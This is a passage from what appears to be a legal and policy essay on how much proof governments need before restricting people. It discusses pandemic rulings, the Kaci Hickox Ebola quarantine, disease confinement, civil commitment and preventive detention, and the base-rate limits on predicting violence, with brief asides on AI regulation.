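*Tandon v. Newsom*, decided in April 2021, made it easier to trigger strict scrutiny. California had limited both religious and secular gatherings in private homes to three households. The Supreme Court held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a government treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise, and it judged comparability by the risk of infection. If the state lets people visit shops and hairdressers with precautions, it must prove that home worship is more dangerous even with the same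 precautions. Justice Elena Kagan objected that California had treated all home gatherings alike, and that the lower courts had found them riskier than a visit to a shop. Early in an epidemic of a new disease, the data needed to compare these risks may not exist yet.

These cases concerned religious worship, which the First Amendment protects alongside speech, and they did not overrule *Jacobson*. In *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Carvalho* (2025), employees of the Los Angeles school district challenged its since-withdrawn COVID-19 vaccination requirement. They argued that *Jacobson* did not apply because the vaccine reduced symptoms but did not stop people from infecting others, which made it a private medical treatment. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had let the suit go ahead in 2024, but a panel of eleven then ruled for the district.

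Under *Carvalho*, a court asks whether officials could reasonably have concluded that the vaccine would protect public health, not whether it actually prevented transmission. The judges ruled before any trial and assumed the employees' factual claims were true, so proving those claims would not have helped the employees. Jacobson's excluded evidence would not have helped him 120 years earlier either.

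### European courts on uncertain science

European judges mostly ask whether a restriction is proportionate to its aim, and they vary how strictly they apply that test. In *Vavřička and Others v. Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Czech law requiring children to be vaccinated against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička had paid a fine of about €110 for not having his two children vaccinated, and nurseries had turned away the children of other applicants. Sixteen of the seventeen judges found no violation of the right to private life.

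The government had to give "relevant and sufficient" reasons, which is more than *Jacobson* required. The judges relied on the broad agreement among medical authorities that vaccination is effective and safe. They also considered the risks, noting that five or six of the roughly 100,000 children vaccinated each year suffered serious and possibly lasting harm, and gave weight to the exemptions for medical reasons and conscience. Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek, who dissented, thought the government should have supplied separate evidence for each disease, such as how it spreads and what share of the population must be immune to stop it. His criticism is strongest for tetanus, which does not pass from person to person, so vaccinating one child does not protect another.

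In November 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on restrictions based on uncertain science. A federal law passed that spring had limited social contact and imposed a night-time curfew in any district where new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people a week for three days. The court started from the principle that a state seriously restricting basic rights may not simply resolve doubts about the facts against the people it restricts. But the state also has a duty to protect life. The court held that where scientists could not give lawmakers a reliable picture, it was enough for lawmakers to have made a reasonable and defensible assessment of the information they had.

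The German court upheld the law. It took statements from scientific and medical bodies on what experts had known at the time, and gave weight to the fact that the restrictions switched on and off with local infection figures and expired at the end of June 2021. The German approach allows lawmakers to act on uncertain science if they examine the existing evidence and do not leave the restriction in place indefinitely. *Jacobson* does not require governments to consult the evidence or set an end date, although a judge could treat failure to do either as a sign that a rule was arbitrary.

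### Kaci Hickox in New Jersey

In October 2014 Kaci Hickox, an American nurse, flew home after a month treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The epidemic in West Africa eventually killed more than 11,000 people. McNulty (2016), in *Hickox v. Christie*, recounts the events hour by hour and takes Hickox's allegations as true because the case had not reached trial.

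She landed at Newark at about 12.30 p.m. on 24 October with a normal temperature. Around 3 p.m. a state official told her by telephone that New Jersey would quarantine her. Later that afternoon a forehead thermometer showed a fever. In an isolation tent at a Newark hospital, the forehead reading was 101.1°F and the oral reading 99.1°F, and the two continued to differ until nearly midnight. A New York laboratory reported a negative Ebola test at 3.14 the next morning, and a federal laboratory confirmed it that afternoon. A state epidemiologist still advised holding her for 72 hours of observation. She left on Monday after about 80 hours.

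In the quarantine order, the state's health commissioner wrote that Hickox had been at high risk of exposure, that she had a fever, and that the department therefore "could not rule out" infection. This put the burden of proof on Hickox, since only evidence that she was free of the virus could have ended her confinement. Nobody who has recently worked near Ebola patients can provide that evidence until the incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms, has passed. She could challenge the order only by writing to the commissioner who had signed it.

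### The Maine ruling

Hickox then went home to Fort Kent, in northern Maine, where the law was much more demanding. Under section 812 of the Maine Legislature's *Public health measures*, a judge who finds a public health threat on clear and convincing evidence must order the least restrictive measures that will effectively protect the public. Commitment to a medical facility can last no longer than 30 days without further review. Another part of the state's law, on compulsory care, requires the health department to prove by clear and convincing evidence both that the person has been exposed to a dangerous disease or is at significant risk of passing it on, and that no less restrictive alternative would protect the public.

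The state asked a court to order Hickox to accept monitoring, stay out of workplaces and public places, and stay three feet from other people. According to Dexter's law review note on the case, *Mayhew V. Hickox*, Chief Judge Charles LaVerdiere granted seven of the state's nine requests on 30 October, based on a sworn statement by the director of Maine's disease control agency. He held a hearing the next morning and dropped most of the restrictions. Hickox had to accept daily monitoring, coordinate her travel with health officials and report any symptoms at once.

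LaVerdiere said the earlier order had been needed to "maintain the status quo", Courthouse News reported. The state had now failed to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had to limit Hickox's movements further to protect others. He did find enough evidence for monitoring, according to Bioethics Today's *Kaci Hickox*. Because each measure needed its own proof, he could require monitoring without confining her.

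The judge decided the case on medical knowledge about Ebola. Symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, and people who carry the virus do not pass it on until they have symptoms. It spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is ill. Hickox had no symptoms, so she was "not infectious", a phrase the judge emphasised. If she fell ill, monitoring would catch it early, and he said isolating her would then become necessary.

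*More on the Maine Ebola Order* (Terry, 2014) reproduces the judge's closing remarks. The judge thanked Hickox for her work and deplored the "bad science" circulating about Ebola. He also wrote that people's fear was real even if it was not entirely rational. He asked her to behave with that fear in mind, but did not count it as evidence that she was dangerous. The parties agreed to keep the order until 10 November, when her incubation period ended, and no full hearing took place.

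### Whether Maine's standard was too high

Dexter argues that the clear-and-convincing standard gave the public too little protection. Hickox had entered the second week after her last exposure, when symptoms were most likely to begin. Her roommate in Africa had caught Ebola without knowing how. Ebola's first symptoms look like flu, so she might have mixed with others before anyone recognised the illness. Past outbreaks had killed about half of those infected, and no cure or vaccine was available. Dexter weighs these risks against a restriction of about two weeks, which Hickox could have spent at home with her partner.

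Dexter also distinguishes quarantine from the Supreme Court's cases on proof. *Addington* made clear and convincing evidence the minimum for committing psychiatric patients, but it concerned confinement with no fixed end. The other cases weighed one person's interests against those of the government or another individual, whereas quarantine weighs one person's liberty against the safety of a whole town. Dexter therefore suggests keeping the duty to choose the mildest measure but lowering the standard of proof, or leaving the decision to the judge's discretion.

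Kaplan's formula, described in the previous section, partly supports him. A deadly outbreak is far worse than two weeks at home, so the probability needed to justify confinement should be low. But H, the harm from failing to restrict, must be measured against the alternative to home quarantine, which was daily monitoring followed by isolation at the first sign of illness. The state needed evidence that quarantine would prevent infections that monitoring would not, and its case rested mainly on how much contact Hickox had had with patients and how suddenly symptoms could begin.

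Dexter's own figures suggest that few such infections would occur. Doctors diagnosed four Ebola cases in the United States that autumn. Two were nurses who had cared for a severely ill man in a Dallas hospital, and the other two had caught the virus in West Africa. One nurse took a flight before her diagnosis, and officials traced and monitored everyone on board. None of the other passengers was among the four cases. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they fit the medical understanding that Ebola spreads through close contact with visibly ill people.

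The harms of quarantine also extended beyond Hickox. Gostin and Friedman (2014), in *State Quarantine Powers Under the Constitution*, argued that a three-week quarantine would discourage health workers from volunteering, at a time when the president of the World Bank said West Africa needed at least 5,000 of them from abroad. A longer epidemic there would send more infected travellers to the United States. If they are right, a false positive in Maine could itself have led to deaths, which raises C as well as H. They did not estimate how many volunteers would be deterred, so the size of this effect is unknown.

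Lowering the standard might not have changed the result. Dexter himself doubts that the clear-and-convincing standard governed the 31 October order, because the section on temporary orders allows a judge to make whatever orders he "deems necessary" and mentions no standard of proof. More importantly, a judge who accepts that a person without symptoms cannot infect anyone would not find that she must stay at home even under a more-likely-than-not standard. Dexter wanted the court to treat Hickox as infectious until the 21 days had passed. The state would then have had to prove only that she had been exposed, which nobody disputed, rather than that she posed a danger.

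### The federal lawsuit

Hickox sued New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, and three health officials in federal court in 2015. Her lawyers argued in *Brief in Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (Siegel, Hyman and colleagues, 2016) that the safeguards of psychiatric commitment also apply to quarantine, so the state needed clear and convincing evidence, from an assessment of Hickox herself, that she was dangerous and that no milder measure would be enough. They stressed that officials had decided to hold her while her temperature was still normal.

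McNulty dismissed these federal claims in September 2016 because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had made it clear that their conduct was unconstitutional. He therefore had to decide only whether any reasonable official would have known that the quarantine was unconstitutional, not whether it actually was. He found no earlier ruling against a quarantine remotely like this one. Few rulings exist to make the law clear, partly because quarantines usually end before a court can rule on them.

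McNulty applied probable cause, the standard courts use for emergency psychiatric detention. The state could meet it easily because New Jersey's regulation allowed officials to quarantine anyone "exposed" to a communicable disease, for as long as the incubation period, if this was medically necessary to prevent its spread. Hickox had plainly worked among Ebola patients, and the officials did not have to accept that her protective clothing had never failed. McNulty also adopted an appeals court's view that a shorter detention needs less compelling evidence, and that a greater possible harm strengthens the case for detention.

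In a 1963 case, officials held a woman for 14 days after she arrived from Stockholm, where there was smallpox, without a vaccination certificate. The judge reasoned that nobody could know whether she had been exposed until the 14 days were over. This reasoning is safer for an infectious disease than for most dangers because the uncertainty ends on a known date. Without such a date, officials could say indefinitely that they cannot rule out the danger.

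McNulty let Hickox's claims under New Jersey law proceed, and the parties settled on terms that included much of what the judge had said the Constitution did not clearly guarantee. According to the ACLU of New Jersey's *Kaci Hickox’s settlement with Christie Administration creates quarantine ‘Bill of Rights’*, the state may quarantine people over Ebola only when medically necessary, and only after exploring less restrictive measures. The order must state its medical basis, and the person may hire a lawyer, demand a hearing and cross-examine witnesses.

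### Tuberculosis, HIV and the federal quarantine rule

For longer confinement, courts have required safeguards closer to those for psychiatric commitment. In *Greene v. Edwards* (1980), West Virginia's highest court heard a challenge from William Greene, whom the state had confined in a hospital under its tuberculosis law. A doctor or health official could start the process by certifying that an infectious patient was unable or unwilling to live without endangering others. Greene got a lawyer only after his hearing had begun.

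The judges saw no relevant difference between confining someone for tuberculosis and for mental illness, so they applied the rules they had already made for psychiatric patients. Gostin and Friedman note that these included the rights to counsel, to confront witnesses and to appeal. The state also had to prove its case by "clear, cogent and convincing" evidence. The court found Greene's hearing inadequate but delayed his release for 30 days so that the state could hold a proper one. McNulty thought the case was of little help to Hickox, because Greene faced a potentially long confinement for a disease he was known to have, while New Jersey had held her briefly to find out whether she was ill.

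The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a much longer case in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005). Eie Enhorn had infected a younger man with HIV before he knew he had it himself. A Swedish medical officer instructed him to tell sexual partners about his infection, use condoms and keep his medical appointments. When he missed several, a court ordered him into hospital isolation. Successive orders covered almost seven years, but he kept running away and spent about a year and a half of that time in isolation.

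The European judges set two requirements for confining someone to prevent infection. The spread of the disease must be dangerous to public health, and confinement must be the last resort, after the authorities have considered milder measures and found them insufficient. HIV met the first requirement. Sweden failed the second because it could not give examples of milder measures it had considered during those years. The judges also saw no sign that Enhorn had infected anyone after receiving the instructions. A government that wants to confine someone under *Enhorn* therefore needs evidence that it considered milder measures and found them insufficient, as well as evidence about the disease.

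American federal officials have a lower threshold. Under a January 2017 rule from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), they may detain a traveller whom they "reasonably believe" to be infected with one of a short list of diseases. The belief must rest on "specific, articulable facts" from which an officer could infer that the person has been exposed and, as a result, may be carrying the infection. This wording closely resembles the reasonable suspicion standard, and "may be" lowers the threshold further because officers need only infer that infection is possible.

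The rule partly makes up for this with later checks. The CDC must reassess the order within 72 hours, and a person who remains confined can then ask for a medical review, with a representative and witnesses. Officials must consider less restrictive alternatives at both stages. However, the government appoints the medical reviewer, and a detainee who wants an independent decision must ask a federal court for release. The CDC first used its quarantine power on a large scale in January 2020, when it held 195 Americans evacuated from Wuhan, China, for 14 days. The quarantine ended on schedule, as it would for any disease with a known incubation period.

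### Why a rule for everyone has needed less proof

General rules need less proof than individual orders because of politics and the kind of facts involved, not because errors in them do less harm. A pointless lockdown harms millions of people, far more than a pointless quarantine of one nurse, which harms the nurse and perhaps some patients abroad. In Kaplan's formula, restricting more people raises C, and it also raises H if each of them might otherwise spread the disease. The ratio between C and H, and so the threshold, can stay the same.

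The political reason is that people who live under a general rule can vote against those who made it. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent without hearing the owners. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impractical to give each a direct voice, and that their protection lies in their power over the lawmakers. Seven years earlier, the Supreme Court had required a hearing for Denver landowners whom the city charged individually for paving a street. A person facing an individual order has no comparable political protection, because the rest of the public loses nothing when officials make a mistake.

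A hearing is useful for establishing facts about a particular person, because that person may have the best evidence. Jacobson and his doctor had the best evidence on whether he was medically unfit for vaccination, but he was no better placed than the legislature to judge whether vaccination reduces smallpox across whole populations. Hickox could contest the facts about her thermometer readings, protective clothing and blood tests, and a judge could weigh them.

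Both reasons weaken when a rule formally applies to everyone but burdens only a few. The Chinese residents of San Francisco had little political power, and most of the city's voters lived outside the quarantine line. Worshippers in Brooklyn could complain that officials had limited their services but left shops open for everyone else. In those cases, judges examined the evidence more closely than *Jacobson* would suggest.

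AI rules with very high thresholds would raise the same difficulty. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall on only a few very large developers. These firms can lobby, as Jew Ho could not, but they cannot count on many others sharing their burden. Officials could also examine each firm's models individually, so they could not claim, as San Francisco's health board did, that there were too many people to know about.

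## What must be proved to commit a dangerous person

In the late 1950s, Massachusetts could commit someone to a mental hospital for being likely to violate the "conventions, or morals of the community". A judge could have demanded overwhelming proof of that and still locked up people who were merely odd. *Risky Business versus Overt Acts* (Mossman, Schwartz and Elam, 2011) reports that only seven American states required a finding of danger at the time. In 22 states a need for care or treatment was enough, and 17 had no specific criteria. The clear-and-convincing standard that the Supreme Court set in *Addington* protects a patient only to the extent that the law defines what the state must prove.

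### Illness without danger

A Florida judge committed Kenneth Donaldson in January 1957, after his father said he had delusions, and the state hospital kept him for nearly 15 years. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), there was no evidence that Donaldson had ever harmed or threatened anyone, including himself, and he had earned his own living for some 14 years before his commitment. A halfway house offered to take him in, and a college friend offered four times, but the hospital's superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused. At trial O'Connor said he had thought Donaldson could not adjust to life outside, but he could not recall why. Donaldson found a responsible job in hotel administration as soon as he was free.

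The justices held unanimously that a state may not confine someone for mental illness alone if he is dangerous to no one and can live safely in freedom. They also ruled that a lawful confinement becomes unlawful once the grounds for it no longer exist.

In *Donaldson*, the Court expressly declined to decide whether a state may confine a harmless person in order to treat him, because Donaldson had received little more than a bed in a room for 60. Lawyers often cite the case as requiring both illness and danger in every commitment, which overstates the holding. The Court also noted that a person who cannot avoid the hazards of freedom is literally "dangerous to himself". Almost every state now allows commitment on that ground, usually called "grave disability", which means that someone cannot meet basic needs such as food and shelter.

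### The recent overt act

On 29 October 1971 two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard outside her home near Milwaukee and took her to a mental health centre. A county judge repeatedly extended her detention without telling her. At a hearing 26 days after she was picked up, he committed her for another 30 days and gave no reason except that she was "mentally ill". The evidence that she had attempted suicide was hearsay, and a hospital psychiatrist testified that she was not currently suicidal. She offered to accept outpatient treatment, but the judge refused.

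In 1972, three federal judges in Wisconsin ruled for Alberta Lessard, who had challenged her commitment for mental illness. They held in *Lessard v. Schmidt* that the state must prove an extreme likelihood of immediate harm, based on "a recent overt act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm". The state had to prove both the illness and the danger beyond reasonable doubt, and explain why less restrictive alternatives were unsuitable. The judges were troubled that a psychiatrist's recommendation would probably be enough to confine someone, when no law would allow confining a man because a sociologist thought him 80 per cent likely to commit a felony.

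*Addington* later rejected reasonable doubt as a constitutional requirement, but the overt-act rule spread. Eight states soon wrote it into their statutes. In Pennsylvania, a patient counts as a danger to others only if he has inflicted or attempted serious bodily harm in the past 30 days and will probably do so again. A threat counts if he has also taken a step to carry it out.

An overt act is useful evidence because a court can establish it like any other past event. A neighbour can testify that a man swung an axe at his brother, and the man's lawyer can cross-examine the neighbour. The act also distinguishes the man from others with the same diagnosis. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients with some illness will seriously injure someone in the coming year, and that a recent assault is ten times as common among those who will as among the rest. A recent assault then raises a patient's odds of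 seriously injuring someone from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent. About nine in ten patients with a recent assault would still not seriously injure anyone that year.

In *United States ex rel. Mathew v. Nelson* (N.D. Ill. 1978), patients asked three federal judges to require Illinois to prove a recent overt act before committing someone as dangerous. The judges heard two experts from each side. The patients' experts cited studies in which psychiatrists predicted violence poorly. The state's experts answered that these studies counted only violence that led to legal proceedings and mostly followed convicted criminals. None of the studies measured whether a recent overt act improved predictions. The patients' evidence also cast doubt on all commitments for dangerousness, which they did not ask the court to end.

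The state's two psychiatrists testified that clinicians can sometimes recognise danger without a recent act. The court had given an example in its order for the hearing, a patient who becomes withdrawn in the same way as before a suicide attempt years earlier but has made no new attempt or threat. The judges accepted that an overt act usually makes a prediction somewhat more reliable, but they refused to require one because doing so would have left Illinois unable to act in cases that were perhaps few but not negligible. They had only the psychiatrists' confidence to go on, since nobody had checked how often clinicians were right when they recognised danger this way.

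Requiring a recent overt act misses people whose first violent act will be serious, and people who decline steadily without threatening anyone. It can also miss people because they are already locked up. Quimbee's *In Matter of Mental Health of D.R.S* describes a Montana man who robbed a shop in 1982 and left the clerk taped up in the cold under a pile of wood. He spent two years in hospital before doctors judged him fit for trial, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges because of the delay. When the state then sought to commit him, the robbery was his only overt act, and it was no longer recent. Courts often interpret "recent" loosely to avoid this problem. A North Carolina court asked only whether the act was close enough in time to have value as evidence.

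### Laws that look further ahead

States cannot set a standard of proof below *Addington*'s, so legislators who want to commit more people change what the state must prove. By 2011, about a third of states allowed commitment of patients at risk of relapse or decline. A 2025 Oregon law lets judges consider past and potential future behaviour, according to Axios' *Oregon law and Trump order aim to expand forced psychiatric care* (2025). Also in 2025, New York clarified that a "substantial risk of harm" can include an inability to meet basic needs.

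Since 1 October 2026, Maryland has let officials act on a substantial risk of harm "even if not imminent" (PRIA, *Maryland SB 0707*, 2026). No one in either chamber voted against the bill in its final votes (LegiScan, *MD SB707*, 2026), although the state's health department had opposed it (Maryland Department of Health, *Letter of Opposition*, 2026).

Federal policy also favours easier commitment. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to seek to reverse court precedents that impede the commitment of mentally ill people who pose risks or cannot care for themselves on the streets. Six disability organisations condemned the order in DREDF's *National Disability Groups Condemn Executive Order Taking Away Civil Liberties* (2025). The order does not change any state's commitment criteria. Meanwhile, Knopf (2026) reports in *'The story is always the same'* that North Carolina's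 leaders are looking for ways to reduce unnecessary commitments.

California has made many more people eligible for conservatorship without lowering its standard of proof. In a conservatorship, a court appoints someone to make decisions for a gravely disabled person, and the state must prove grave disability beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof. A 2023 law, Senate Bill 43, extended the definition of grave disability to people who cannot protect their own safety or get necessary medical care, and to people whose only disorder is a severe addiction.

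### The case for wider commitment, and the case against

Supporters of wider commitment argue that a person with psychosis, who has lost touch with reality, may not believe he is ill and may refuse treatment he would be glad of once he recovered. If the law requires a recent attack or threat, his family has to wait for one, and the relatives who live with him may be its victims. In the meantime, he may lose his job, home and friends. Psychiatrists also associate long periods of untreated psychosis with poorer recovery. Sometimes the police arrive before any doctor does. *This law was supposed to force more Californians into mental health treatment* (Kendall and Wiener, 2026) describes the case of Annis Pereyra, whose son Tony was killed by law enforcement officers during a mental health crisis.

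Staying out of hospital does not always mean staying free. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) recounts how the United States closed 84 per cent of its state hospital beds between 1970 and 2018, while the community clinics meant to replace them often lacked money. Many patients moved between hospitals, jails and the street. Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll attributed 4 to 7 per cent of the growth in imprisonment between 1980 and 2000, excluding jails, to the closures. In Kaplan's terms, H includes harm to the patient as well as to others, and treatment that restores his ability to choose reduces C. A larger H and a smaller C both justify acting on a lower probability.

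Opponents point out that people with cancer may refuse to go to hospital. The *Lessard* judges thought mentally ill people should have the same choice unless the state proves they cannot make it. Commitment can mean a police escort, forced medication and lasting stigma, and committed people may avoid doctors afterwards. Vague criteria also let officials remove homeless people whom the public does not want to see. Psychiatrists' forecasts of danger are often wrong, as the next section explains.

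Confinement for treatment also presumes that the hospital can treat the patient, but Donaldson's hospital did not treat him. The American Psychiatric Association neither supports nor opposes laws that allow commitment for addiction, because research has not yet shown that they work. Patients may face a higher risk of overdose after they leave.

California provides some evidence on both sides. People whom courts there ordered into outpatient treatment had 52 per cent fewer hospitalisations and 61 per cent less violent behaviour. People usually enter such programmes at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. In 2020 the state auditor found no evidence that California needed wider criteria for commitment, and blamed a shortage of treatment. Patients were waiting an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed.

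Legislators widened the criteria anyway. Kendall and Wiener found that by November 2026 the number of conservatorships had barely changed in most of the state's largest counties. In Santa Barbara County it had fallen by 1 per cent since the law took effect there in July 2025. The law brought neither the help families had hoped for nor the mass confinement disability advocates had feared. It is still new, but these figures support the auditor's view that a shortage of beds and staff limits commitment more than the statute's wording does.

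### What a past crime proves

In September 1975 police arrested Michael Jones for trying to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C. The maximum sentence was one year. Jones pleaded insanity, prosecutors did not contest the plea, and a court sent him to a mental hospital. To get out, he had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that he was no longer ill or no longer dangerous. After more than a year in the hospital, he asked the courts to release him or make the government meet the *Addington* standard.

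In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit a defendant acquitted by reason of insanity. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the *Addington* Court had worried about committing people for merely eccentric behaviour, and that a crime is not mere eccentricity. He added that a defendant who raises insanity himself has less reason to complain of a mistake. The majority thought a proven crime "certainly indicates dangerousness", even if it was a non-violent theft. The hospital could hold Jones for longer than any prison sentence he might have received.

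Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Court had required clear and convincing evidence in Addington's case even though Addington had not denied assaulting people and jurors had heard about the assaults. How much a past act shows about future danger depends on the act, and an attempt to steal a jacket shows very little.

The Court limited *Jones* nine years later in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). Louisiana had committed Terry Foucha after a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity of burglary and a firearms offence. Doctors later found no sign of mental illness and thought he had probably had a drug-induced psychosis. He had an antisocial personality, which they did not class as a mental illness, and he had got into fights in the hospital. One doctor would not certify that he was harmless. Under state law, Foucha had to stay until he proved that he was not dangerous.

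By five votes to four, the Court ruled that a state may hold such a person only while he is both mentally ill and dangerous. Justice Byron White reasoned that Louisiana could otherwise keep any convict with a personality disorder after his sentence ended because he might offend again. The illness requirement limits whom the state may confine on a forecast of danger. It does not strengthen the evidence for that forecast, since Foucha may have been as dangerous as many patients. A statute that restricted AI researchers or companies before any harm occurred would have no such requirement, so only its definition of danger would limit whom it could restrict.

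### Sexual offenders and self-control

Kansas tested that limit with a 1994 law on "sexually violent predators". Prosecutors could seek to commit a sexual offender indefinitely when he was about to leave prison if he had a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that made him likely to offend again. Leroy Hendricks, who had molested children over several decades, admitted that he could not control the urge when he was under stress. A jury found beyond reasonable doubt that he met the definition.

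The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). According to Mossman and colleagues, the Court considered the law the same kind of measure as ordinary psychiatric commitment because it required a condition that made dangerous behaviour "difficult, if not impossible" to control. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed, but warned that "mental abnormality" might prove too imprecise a category to justify confinement.

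In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002) the state argued that it did not have to prove any lack of control. The Court disagreed and required "proof of serious difficulty in controlling behavior", though not a total lack of control. The difficulty had to be enough to distinguish the offender from an ordinary criminal who is likely to reoffend. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in dissent that trial judges would have no idea what to tell jurors.

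His objection is serious, because prosecutors often have to infer the lack of control from the same crimes they use to prove the danger. A man who keeps offending may be unable to stop or may not want to, and his record is the same either way. American psychiatrists had compared the line between an impulse someone cannot resist and one he does not resist to the line between twilight and dusk. If jurors treat repeated crimes as proof of both elements, they may in practice be deciding only whether the man is dangerous.

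### Review and release

Commitment has no fixed end, so a patient's freedom depends on what must be proved at later reviews. Under the Washington, D.C., statutes at issue in *Jones*, even patients never accused of a crime had to prove their recovery by a preponderance of the evidence to get a court to release them. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Pathways for Individuals with Mental Health Disorder*, the state's 2026 act directs courts to end a commitment when the person no longer poses a substantial risk of serious harm to others, but limits how soon someone who loses a trial can have another.

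Who bears the burden of proof matters more at release than at commitment, because a person in a locked ward cannot show how he would behave outside. Minnesota began a commitment programme for sexual offenders in 1994. By 2015 it held about 700 people and had never fully discharged anyone. A federal judge ruled the programme unconstitutional that year, partly because it did not regularly check whether each person still met the criteria for commitment, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2017.

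### Europe and German preventive detention

In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for psychiatric confinement. Objective medical evidence must reliably show a true mental disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to warrant compulsory confinement, and confinement may continue only as long as the disorder does. The court added that a state may not detain people merely because their views or behaviour depart from what is normal in their society. It did not require an overt act or set a standard of proof such as clear and convincing evidence. It did require a hearing, which Dutch courts had not given Frits Winterwerp when they repeatedly renewed his confinement.

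Germany also detains dangerous people who are not mentally ill. Its criminal courts can order preventive detention to follow the prison term for a serious crime, usually when the offender has earlier convictions. Past crimes therefore limit who can be detained, as mental illness does under *Foucha*. In 1998 legislators removed the ten-year limit on a first period of preventive detention, even for people who were already detained.

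One of them, known in the case as M., was sentenced to five years for attempted murder and robbery in 1986 and should have been released by 2001. In *M. v. Germany* (2009) the European Court ruled that his conviction could not justify holding him longer, because the court that convicted him could have ordered at most ten years of detention after his sentence. Germany also argued that it was preventing new crimes, but the judges found that the time, place and victims of those possible crimes were not specific enough. Because M. was held in an ordinary prison with a few extra privileges, they treated the detention as a penalty, which a state may not lengthen after the crime.

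In May 2011 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared all the rules on preventive detention unconstitutional, mainly because detainees, who had already served their punishment, lived in conditions too similar to prison. It gave legislators two years to replace the rules. Until then, courts could keep people like M. in detention only if they had a mental disorder and if specific facts about them or their conduct showed a high danger that they would commit the gravest violent or sexual crimes.

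The new law took effect in 2013. Detainees live apart from prisoners and must be offered therapy, and a court reviews each case at least once a year. After ten years the court must release the detainee unless it finds a danger that he will commit crimes that gravely injure their victims. It therefore becomes harder to keep a German detainee in detention as time passes, whereas Jones had to prove that he should be released, starting with the first hearing after his commitment.

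## How accurately danger can be predicted

Every commitment law depends on a prediction that a person will do harm. Researchers can check such a prediction only if officials release people whom experts consider dangerous or hold them under less security, which officials seldom do willingly. In 1966 a Supreme Court ruling forced New York to do this for nearly a thousand patients.

### The Baxstrom patients

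In 1961, New York moved Johnnie Baxstrom, who was serving a short sentence for assault, to Dannemora, a prison hospital for mentally ill convicts. His sentence ended that December, but the state kept him there because its psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection, partly because other people facing commitment could have a jury decide their cases. The state then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff dreaded their arrival.

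Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* describes what happened to them. He worked for the state department that ran the civil hospitals, and his team collected detailed records for 246 patients, a fifth of the men and all 47 women. Four and a half years after the transfers, half of the patients were still in civil hospitals, a third were living in the community and 14 per cent had died. Only 26 of the 967 had gone back to a hospital for the criminally insane. In the sample, 20 per cent had some record of assault, in hospital or outside. Civil hospitals released 121 of the sample, who spent an average of 28.5 months in the community. Police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine, mostly of minor offences.

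The psychiatrists had clearly kept many people under high security who did not need it. The study is weaker evidence of how all 967 would have behaved if released, since half never left hospital and arrest records miss unreported violence. The patients were also middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in institutions. Steadman warned that they did not resemble the younger men courts were then sending to such hospitals.

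The psychiatrists did have some skill at predicting danger. In the two years before the ruling they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and 6 per cent of those patients had a recorded assault, compared with 20 per cent of the Baxstrom patients. Age explains part of that gap, because the approved patients were about ten years older.

Steadman also looked for characteristics that could have identified the 26 patients who went back. They were younger, with an average age of 33 against 47 for the whole group, and the men among them scored higher on a 15-point scale of criminal history, 9.2 against 6.0. Criminal history was therefore linked to going back, but more than 90 per cent of patients who scored 9 or above never returned, so a decision to keep everyone with such a score would have been wrong about more than nine in ten of them.

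### One prediction in three

In *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981), the psychologist John Monahan reviewed studies of how well clinicians predict violence. He concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence over several years, even among mentally ill people in institutions who had already been violent. He also told clinicians that the "most important single piece of information" for a prediction was the base rate, and that they often did not have it.

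The arithmetic needs two more quantities. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous people whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of harmless people whom it leaves alone. The share of flagged people who are truly dangerous, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is then:

(sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Take a test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity, and apply it to a million people.

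| | Base rate of 5% | Base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people | 50,000 | 100 |
| Dangerous people flagged | 40,000 | 80 |
| Harmless people flagged | 190,000 | 199,980 |
| Share of flagged people who are dangerous | about 17% | about 0.04% |

The test is equally good in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by four (0.8 divided by 0.2) whatever the base rate, so when danger is very rare, a flagged person is still very unlikely to be dangerous. For half of the flagged people in the second column to be dangerous, the test would have to catch the same 80 while wrongly flagging only about one harmless person in 12,500. The same calculation applies to screening the users of an AI model for a rare would-be attacker.

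Clinicians could therefore have done much better than chance and still produced Monahan's figure. If one patient in ten in a group will be violent, picking names at random is right one time in ten. A clinician whose predictions of violence are right one time in three does much better, but still flags two harmless people for every dangerous one. Whether that is tolerable depends on Kaplan's ratio. Acting on a one-in-three probability makes sense if leaving a dangerous person free is more than twice as bad as restricting a harmless one. At 17 per cent it must be almost five times as bad, and at 0.04 per cent about 2,500 times.

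### Clinical judgement and scored instruments

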